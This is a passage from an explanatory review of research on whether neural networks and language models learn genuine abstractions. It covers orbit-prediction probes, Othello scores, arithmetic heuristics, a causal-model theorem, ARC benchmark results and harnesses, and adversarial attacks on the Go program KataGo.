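The first formula mostly shows that the network's predictions bore little relation to the true forces. It does not depend on distance, and it is nearly constant because cos(cos(x)) always lies between 0.54 and 1. These formulas should therefore not be read as laws that the network computes. The comparison with the oracle is also uneven. The oracle received each planet's mass directly, but the network could not infer it from the positions, because a planet's mass has no effect on its orbit in the simulation. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two force values from each test system in the training data. In another experiment, with two bodies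 of similar mass whose motions do reveal both masses, the search still returned a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

They also gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's coordinates at 450 times, with ten force magnitudes, and asked for the remaining magnitudes. Most predictions were poor, although all three models had surely trained on texts that state Newton's law. The prompt did not label the magnitudes as forces, so the models first had to recognise the problem.

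### Positions on a line and Othello again

The two scores apply directly to problems with discrete states. In the lattice task, a counter moves along a line of five positions. The table shows results for networks pretrained to predict the next move and for a transformer without that pretraining.

| Network | Lattice, R-IB | Lattice, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (RNN) | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
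| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

All the pretrained networks predicted legal moves at least 99% of the time, yet none came close to 1 on both scores in Othello. Vafa and colleagues found that this was likely because the networks tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same next moves. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. To predict a legal move, a network needs to know only which moves are legal, so it can do its training task perfectly with a model that is coarser than the full board.

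The lattice shows the same effect. All moves are legal at the three middle positions, so a transformer only has to detect whether the counter is at an end, which it can do by looking back over the whole sequence at every step. The other networks carry a running summary forward and can't look back, so they have to track the exact position. This probably explains why the transformer did worst on the lattice.

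Low scores in Othello are compatible with the successful probes and interventions. A network may encode the board along with other things, such as the order of the moves, and fine-tuning on arbitrary labels can draw on any of them. Vafa and colleagues' transfer tests suggest that pretraining taught the transformer more about the board than the scores imply. They trained networks to predict whether black or white had more discs. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% without pretraining, although pretraining had not raised its R-IB and had lowered its D-IB. Counting discs needs only a simple sum over squares, so an encoding of individual squares helps much more with this task than with predicting a random label for each whole board.

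### Can other training choices produce Newton's law?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed because of how it was built to represent position. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a separate, random starting representation, so the network had to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of position from the learned representations had an R² of 0.86, which Liu and colleagues consider too imprecise for computing distances, let alone forces.

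They gave the network continuous coordinates instead of bins, added noise to the past positions during training so that it learned to tolerate its own errors, and varied how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probe read the force better than the dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. The network with 100 positions had fitted a curve, as Kepler did, while the one with two represented something closer to Newton's force.

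The evidence for a Newtonian model is weaker than these numbers suggest. If the time step Δt is short and the planet has unit mass, Newton's law implies

next position ≈ 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + Δt² · force

A network that sees only two positions and predicts the next one accurately has in effect computed the force. If its activations also retain both inputs, a linear probe can recover the horizontal and vertical components of the force by subtraction. Good prediction therefore nearly guarantees that the probe will succeed on these components, but not on the force's magnitude. Every orbit in the dataset had the same star in the same place, so the experiments did not test whether the network had learned how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe. They speculate that the Newtonian network will generalise better to unfamiliar situations,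 though the long-context network made better long-range forecasts.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning on forces. They first trained a network, without force labels, on positions relative to the star and had it predict how its representation of a planet would change as the planet moved. They then fine-tuned it on 25 forces per orbit and compared the force directions it predicted with the true ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The network averaged 0.54, compared with 0.34 for one with ordinary training. With the star's mass doubled and no further training, the averages fell to 0.41 and 0.27.

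The training choices therefore mattered, but 0.54 corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees, still far from Newton's law. The comparison also rests on a single pretraining run. In the same experiments, the extra objective made the position forecasts more accurate, but the planet's angular momentum, which should have stayed constant, drifted further.

### The same picture from two different networks

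Two networks can produce the same output for every input and still differ internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre as input, and outputs the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's entire behaviour, and each internal unit's activations across all the pixels also form a picture.

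Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations on them, over many generations and with no fixed target. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture. Changing individual weights in the Picbreeder network tended to vary the skull in an orderly way that kept it a skull, while doing the same in the trained network tended to distort the picture.

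The trained network's representation has been described as fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and entangled because pieces that should be independent affect each other. Suppose two networks draw the same symmetrical face. One computes each pixel's distance from the vertical midline and draws both eyes with the same units, so changing one weight makes both eyes larger. The other draws each eye with separate units, so the same change enlarges only one eye and perhaps bends the jaw.

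The experiment shows that two networks can behave identically but have very different representations, and that the difference matters when the weights change, as they do in further training. It doesn't show that a fractured representation makes a network brittle on new inputs, because the two networks agree on every pixel. It also can't identify what caused the difference in representation, because the networks differ in their training algorithm, in whether there was a fixed target, and in whether people had repeatedly chosen pictures from among variations, which may favour networks that vary well. Kumar and colleagues say that gradient descent need not always produce fracture, and the network for modular addition supports this, since it used the same five frequencies for every pair of numbers.

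Their claim about large models is a hypothesis, since they did not measure fracture in a language model. They suggest that fracture harms generalisation most where training data are sparse, because the model may fail to apply a principle there that it applies elsewhere. If a model has one mechanism for arithmetic in physics problems and a separate one for arithmetic in calculus, improving one would not improve the other.

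### How language models add

Studies of arithmetic come closer to testing the hypothesis in language models. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) traced how several language models do simple sums and found what they call a bag of heuristics. Many units respond to simple patterns, such as answers within a certain range or with a certain remainder after division, and raise the scores of answers that fit. For 47 + 36, one unit might raise the scores of answers from 80 to 89, and another the scores of answers that end in 3. Only 83 fits both patterns. If the first unit wrongly raised the scores of answers from 70 to 79 instead, the model would answer 73. Vafa and colleagues cite this work alongside a 2024 analysis that describes the Othello network as a bag of heuristics too.

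Such a collection can be accurate over the range covered in training without storing the rule for addition in any single place. It would also be brittle when a convention changes. Adding numbers that end in 7 and 6 gives a final digit of 3 in base 10 but 4 in base 9, so a unit that learned to raise the probability of 3 would now promote a wrong answer. This could help explain why GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 98% in base 10 to 39% in base 9, but nobody has examined GPT-4's activations to check.

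Heuristics differ from an algorithm partly in how many inputs they cover. Like a heuristic, each of the five frequencies in the network for modular addition is an unreliable clue by itself, and only the sum of the five clues identifies the answer. But those clues apply to every pair of numbers, while each heuristic in a language model applies to only some addition problems.

### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

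*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Such a model specifies which variables affect which and with what probabilities. The paper measures performance by regret, the shortfall from the best achievable average payoff. If regret is at most δ under every shift, an observer can work out the causal model from the agent's choices. The recovered probabilities are exact when δ is zero, and their error grows roughly in proportion to δ when δ is small.

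A simple case shows how the proof works. An agent earns 1 point if it carries an umbrella on a rainy day or leaves it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. Rain falls naturally with a probability p that the observer doesn't know. The observer announces that, with probability q, a machine will make it rain anyway. The chance of rain is then

q + (1 − q) · p

A perfect agent starts carrying the umbrella when this probability passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2. Next, the observer forces a barometer's needle to "rain", and then to "dry". If the agent still switches at 0.375 both times, the observer can infer from its choices that the needle doesn't cause rain, although the two are correlated in ordinary data. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch slightly too early or too late, and the observer's estimate of p would then lie between about 0.16 and 0.24.

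The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The agent must do well under every shift in a very large family, which includes forcing any relevant variable to any value and all random mixtures of such changes.
- It must be able to adapt its choices to each shift, so it needs to know or find out what has changed.
- Its decision must not affect the variables that, together with the decision, determine the payoff. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather.
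- The best decision must differ between some shifts. If an umbrella were always best, the agent's choices would reveal nothing.

The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are a few finely balanced ones in which different causal models lead to the same choices. The result also covers only variables that affect the payoff.

Good results on a few shifted test sets don't show that a network has a causal model, because the theorem requires success on all of the shifts. The theorem also places no constraint on how the agent stores what it knows. The observer recovers the model from the agent's choices, so an enormous table listing the right choice for every shift would meet the requirement as well as a compact set of rules would. A network could therefore meet it with a badly fractured representation.

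The theorem does imply that an agent without an approximately correct causal model must fail under some shift in the family, however well it does on familiar data. It doesn't identify that shift or establish whether anyone will encounter it in practice. It also doesn't apply directly to the taxi networks, because every turn they choose changes the taxi's location.

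## Does brittleness show that abstractions are missing?

Brittleness is evidence that a network lacks an abstraction, but often weak evidence, because a system that has a rule can fail to apply it for other reasons. An abstraction here means one internal variable or procedure that a network applies to every case it covers, whatever the surface form. Many critics of neural networks argue roughly as follows:

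1. Anyone who has a rule applies it whatever the surface form of the problem.
2. Networks that solve a problem in its familiar form fail when only the surface changes.
3. Therefore these networks do not have the rule.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Networks often fail after such changes, though sometimes the change also makes the problem harder. The other premise, that anyone who has a rule always applies it, is more doubtful.

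### Three versions of the argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that anyone who understands the sentence "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They call this property systematicity, and explain it by saying that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. The networks they discuss have no such parts, so such a network could infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". A designer could build a network without these gaps, but the architecture wouldn't explain why minds never have them. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind is not a network of this kind, except perhaps as the hardware on which a system of symbols runs.

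That exception makes the argument hard to refute with a successful network. *Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma: a network theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought isn't an alternative to the language-of-thought theory. Lake and Baroni's 2023 network learned to combine new words systematically, which shows that training can produce the behaviour, but its answers alone don't show whether it uses symbols internally.

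In the late 1990s, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus developed a version of this argument about variables. A rule such as "the output is the same as the input" holds for any input, and Marcus argued that standard networks learn it only for inputs like those in training. Suppose a network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers, but every number in training is even, so the last digit is always 0. Given 1011, a person would copy it correctly, but a network with separate weights for each output digit will probably answer 1010, because training has only pushed the last output towards 0.

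This example depends on the network's design. A network that uses the same weights for every digit can learn copying from the first three digits and then copy the last one correctly. A defender of Marcus can reply that sharing the weights builds in the variable he said was missing.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. With unlimited data, a system can become highly skilled and still generalise poorly. If one system reaches 90% accuracy after three examples and another after three million, their scores are the same despite the difference in efficiency. Chollet's definition makes generalisation a matter of degree, so a failure on a new task shows low efficiency, not the complete absence of a rule. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary, questions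 whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this efficiency but accepts that the efficiency is one sign of it.

### Would a person with the rule always apply it?

People also do worse when the content is unfamiliar. In the Wason selection task, a psychology experiment, most people choose the wrong cards to test an if-then rule about letters and numbers, but most choose correctly when a rule with the same logic is about the legal drinking age.

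Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss a similar failure. "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" is grammatical, but hardly anyone can follow it. They distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows, from performance, which also depends on memory and attention, so they do not conclude that English speakers lack the rule for embedding clauses. Their evidence is that people often do better with more time, more motivation, or pencil and paper, none of which adds to their knowledge of grammar.

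They did not think the same defence applied to networks, because giving a network more memory meant adding units, which changes the network itself. That reasoning no longer holds for language models, which can write notes or run code without changing their parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, almost always failed the largest hidden-formula puzzles on its own but solved most of them with code.

Critics can answer that if a defender may blame any failure on performance limitations, no evidence could prove the defender wrong. The defender should therefore name the limitation and show that removing it restores the right answers. Worked examples restored most of the accuracy GPT-4 lost on base-9 addition, which partly meets this standard. Critics can also compare the model's drop in accuracy with people's. If people lose 5 points and a model loses 50, the defender can't dismiss the model's drop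 by pointing out that people make mistakes too.

An abstraction may also be partial, like the modular-addition network's procedure, which works only for a fixed range of numbers. But if people who claim that a network has learned an abstraction narrow its scope after each failure, no test can refute the claim, so they need to state the scope before the test.

Bayes' theorem shows how strongly a failed test should count as evidence that a network lacks a rule. Suppose the network is equally likely to have the rule or lack it, and that networks without it fail the test 90% of the time. If networks with the rule fail 5% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that this network has it from 50% to about 5%. If they fail 60% of the time, perhaps because the test needs a very long answer, the probability falls only to 40%.

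### Letter strings in a new alphabet

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave GPT-3 and 57 students problems such as "If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to?" The expected answer is *ijkm*, because the last letter changes to its successor. GPT-3 scored above the average student on most types of problem, without training on the task. The students' scores varied widely, and the researchers counted as correct the answer that they themselves took to show abstract reasoning, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) points out.

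GPT-3's training text contained the alphabet many times, so it may have learned which letter follows which without learning the general idea of a successor. Critics tested this by changing the order of the alphabet. If a new alphabet begins *h, q, b, t, m*, then replacing the last letter of *hqb* with its successor should give *hqt*. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) reports that GPT-3 did badly with a synthetic alphabet, and also when letters moved by a larger interval, while people still did well.

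Lewis and Mitchell found a similar pattern. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) reports that the GPT models they tested solved about 60% of problems in the ordinary alphabet, somewhat fewer than adults did. The models had great difficulty with an alphabet of unfamiliar symbols, but people did not, so human fallibility can't explain these failures.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that language models can also solve the altered problems. They see counting as the obstacle, because a solver has to work out positions in an unfamiliar list. This is a claim about performance, and it fits problems that move a letter two places better than problems that move it one place. A solver has to find the letter in the printed alphabet and count to move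 it two places, but only has to copy the next letter to move it one.

Researchers can test whether counting is the obstacle by asking a model directly for the letter two places after *q*. If it can't answer correctly, the analogy problem is partly a test of counting. If it can but still fails the analogy, counting isn't the obstacle. People had to count too, so critics are right that the models did worse than people at the whole task. But poor counting would not show that a model lacks the idea of a successor. The tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

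### Rules for coloured grids

Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test how well a system learns a new rule from a few examples. Each task has several pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to apply this rule to a new grid and get every cell right. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a task in which each row of a 3 × 3 grid has one grey cell, and the position of that cell determines the colour of the whole row in the output.

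Progress was slow at first and then very fast. Willison (2024) quotes a statement in which Chollet gives the scores for the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 has harder tasks of the same kind, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive environments.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% or 87.5%, depending on computing power (o3, December 2024) |
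| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% (all leading models, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Leading models now score above the average person on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that ARC Prize, which runs the tests, included only tasks that at least two untrained people had solved. But one person typically solves only some of them. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (March 2026) puts average human accuracy at 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

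The same survey found that every system tested on both versions lost between 23% and 77% of its accuracy on the newer one, ARC-AGI-2. Four months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, so it can have lost at most 7.5%. The earlier drops therefore did not reflect a lasting limit.

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the same model in different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test requires a model to explore an environment, learn how it works, find out what the goal is and plan its actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, and the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. With the same parameters, GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher in the Provider Adapter,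 so most of its failures in the Standard harness don't show that it lacked the abilities the test requires.

OpenAI had already complained about an official harness that discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. The model scored 7.8% in that harness. The Decoder reports that OpenAI argued a benchmark always measures the technical set-up as well as the model, and that ARC Prize replied that standard conditions make comparisons fair. Standard conditions are useful for ranking models, but a low score under them may reflect poor memory.

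Some harnesses do more than preserve memory. The Decoder also reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-designed harness, scored 97.1% in an environment the designers knew and 0% in an unfamiliar one. Much of the successful strategy in the familiar environment probably came from the designers. A fair test of competence can therefore give a model more memory, but not a strategy for the particular task.

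### Right answers from unintended rules

High scores can also overstate competence. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced simpler ARC-style tasks, organised around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models 480 of these tasks and asked for the rule as well as the answer. They then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

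In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so a rule that uses them is a shortcut.

The table shows results for models that could run code. They received each grid either as text, with a digit for each colour, or as an image.

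| Model | Correct grids, text | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, images | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw images, produced 73.0% of the grids correctly. About 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, a much smaller share than o3's. However, the researchers could not classify the rules behind another 19%. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. The true difference is probably large, since people are unlikely to have been wrong in every unclear case, but its size is uncertain.

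With images, accuracy understated the models' grasp of the rules. All three stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, partly because they struggled to read a grid's size from a picture. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) also found that replacing text with images lowered performance on ARC.

A model may not have used the rule it states, but Beger and colleagues found that the output grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked. They also replaced the usual digits with symbols such as "!" and "&" to test whether GPT-5.2 depended on the digits. Its average accuracy over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

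They interpret this drop as overfitting to the digits. The drop does show that the surface form affected the model. But the model kept about four fifths of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, which it could hardly have done by relying only on patterns of digits. The symbols may also be harder for the model to read. A simple control would be to have it translate symbol grids back into digits, which requires no knowledge of the rule.

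### Using the same rule in different ways

Someone who understands a rule should be able to do more with it than complete one grid. *PotARCin* tests five other uses: writing a program for the rule, judging whether input-output pairs follow it, inventing a new pair, repairing a faulty pair, and working back from an output to a possible input. Five leading models from early 2026 completed between 63% and 89% of ordinary ARC-AGI-1 test grids, but passed all five of these tests on only 21% to 58% of tasks.

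Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time. To separate this effect from a failure to transfer the rule, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed everything. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different uses and in 20.2% of trials with five repeats of the same use. Most of these failures therefore came from unreliability that would have appeared even if the use had stayed the same.

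*PotARCin* also reports that models contradict rules they have programmed correctly. When a model wrote a correct program but answered another question wrongly, the program and the answer agreed in only 21% of cases. Low agreement is almost inevitable, because a correct program disagrees with a wrong answer. The errors themselves are more useful evidence, since writing a correct program shows that the model had found the rule. On 50 new tasks, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. People did not take the five tests, so it is unclear how much of the models' failure reflects a lack of understanding.

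In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) instead applied each rule to ten test grids. They generated 1,600 new tasks and tested open-weight models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%.

If the model had learned some rules perfectly and the others not at all, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of tasks and none in the rest. If its chance of success had been the same and independent for every grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of tasks. The actual result lies between these two figures. The model solved some but not all of the grids in 70% of tasks, which could mean that it had a partial rule or that it made mistakes applying the right one. Solving all ten is also a strict standard, since a solver that has learned every rule but makes mistakes on 5% of grids would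 meet it in only 60% of tasks.

The same study illustrates Chollet's point about experience. An 18-million-parameter network trained from scratch on three examples per task solved all ten grids in 2% of tasks. When trained on 24 examples per task, it solved all ten in 58%, more than twice Qwen3.5-27B's share. But the small network had trained on the rules it was tested on, while Qwen3.5-27B had to infer them from three examples in its prompt.

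The researchers also looked for shared representations. In Qwen3.5-27B, tasks that required the same kind of operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to have similar activations. A task was closer to another with the same operation than to one with a different operation in up to 73% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. The figure was still 72% after the researchers matched tasks for visual similarity. This suggests that the network represents some operations independently of the particular grid, but Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the network uses these representations to find its answers.

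### The ring that beats a Go program

Go programs are one case where extra computation did not fix the failure. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last empty point next to it. The rule is the same for groups of any shape.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to exploit KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. The attacking program leads KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captures the ring before KataGo defends it. The attack worked even when KataGo's search used ten million visits, or steps of looking ahead, per move. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

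This adversarial attack does not measure how often KataGo fails in ordinary games. But a general understanding of capture should cover rings too, so even a rare failure matters. KataGo plays so well that it must have learned something that works for most groups. It seems to have learned an abstraction with a gap, probably in how the network judges positions, because the search relies on those judgements.

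KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that this helped but did not remove the weakness. A new attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. Another, using a larger and more oblong ring, won 56% against the May 2024 version, which had been trained further. People find these positions easy to handle. A program that had learned the general rule from the first rings should not have been so vulnerable to a larger one, so the retraining seems mainly to have increased the range of positions KataGo could handle. These results don't show whether later versions still have the weakness.

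### What rising scores could mean

Higher scores on ARC could come from learned abstractions, wider coverage in training, or search at test time. Wider coverage is plausible because developers have trained models on ARC tasks and can generate many more of the same kind. According to Chollet, o3 was trained on the public training set.

Search is plausible because a solver can check a proposed rule against the examples. If each attempt has a probability p of producing the right rule, and wrong rules always fail the check, then k independent attempts succeed with probability

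1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, at least one of 172 independent attempts succeeds 82% of the time. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 scored 12 points higher when it used 172 times as much computing power, though it did not necessarily spend that power on independent attempts. This calculation is also too optimistic for ARC, because unintended rules can pass the check. Search still depends on abstraction in one sense, since a solver has to be able to propose the right rule before it can select it.

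Experiments could separate these explanations, because they predict different results.

| Experiment | Learned abstraction | Wider coverage | Search at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without similar tasks | Small drop | Large drop | Small drop |
| Allow one short attempt | Small drop | Small drop | Large drop |
| Edit the activations that seem to encode a rule | Same change in every task that uses the rule | Change in only some of these tasks | No clear prediction |

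Outsiders can limit a commercial model's reasoning, but they can't retrain the model or edit its activations. Researchers can also test open models with Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe. Rising scores alone can't show whether a model lacks abstractions, because even the causal model theorem applies only to agents that do well under a very wide range of distribution shifts.

### Predictions that failed

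Sceptics have repeatedly treated a current failure as a lasting limit. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that classical symbol systems were the only known mechanism for pervasive systematicity. The first SCAN results seemed to support this claim, but a standard transformer later learned to use "jump" in new combinations after suitable training. After o3's results in 2024, Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". In *The Illusion of Thinking*, performance collapsed on larger puzzles, which also looked like a limit on reasoning. Later tests with code suggest that much of this kind of difficulty comes from carrying out long calculations.

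Optimists have made the opposite mistake and treated high scores as proof of general ability. GPT-3 beat students at letter-string analogies but did badly when the alphabet changed. o3 matched people on ConceptARC but relied on unintended rules more often than they did. Models had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-1 by early 2026, yet The Decoder reported that all leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared that March. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in the Standard harness, so the low initial scores weren't proof of a permanent limit either.
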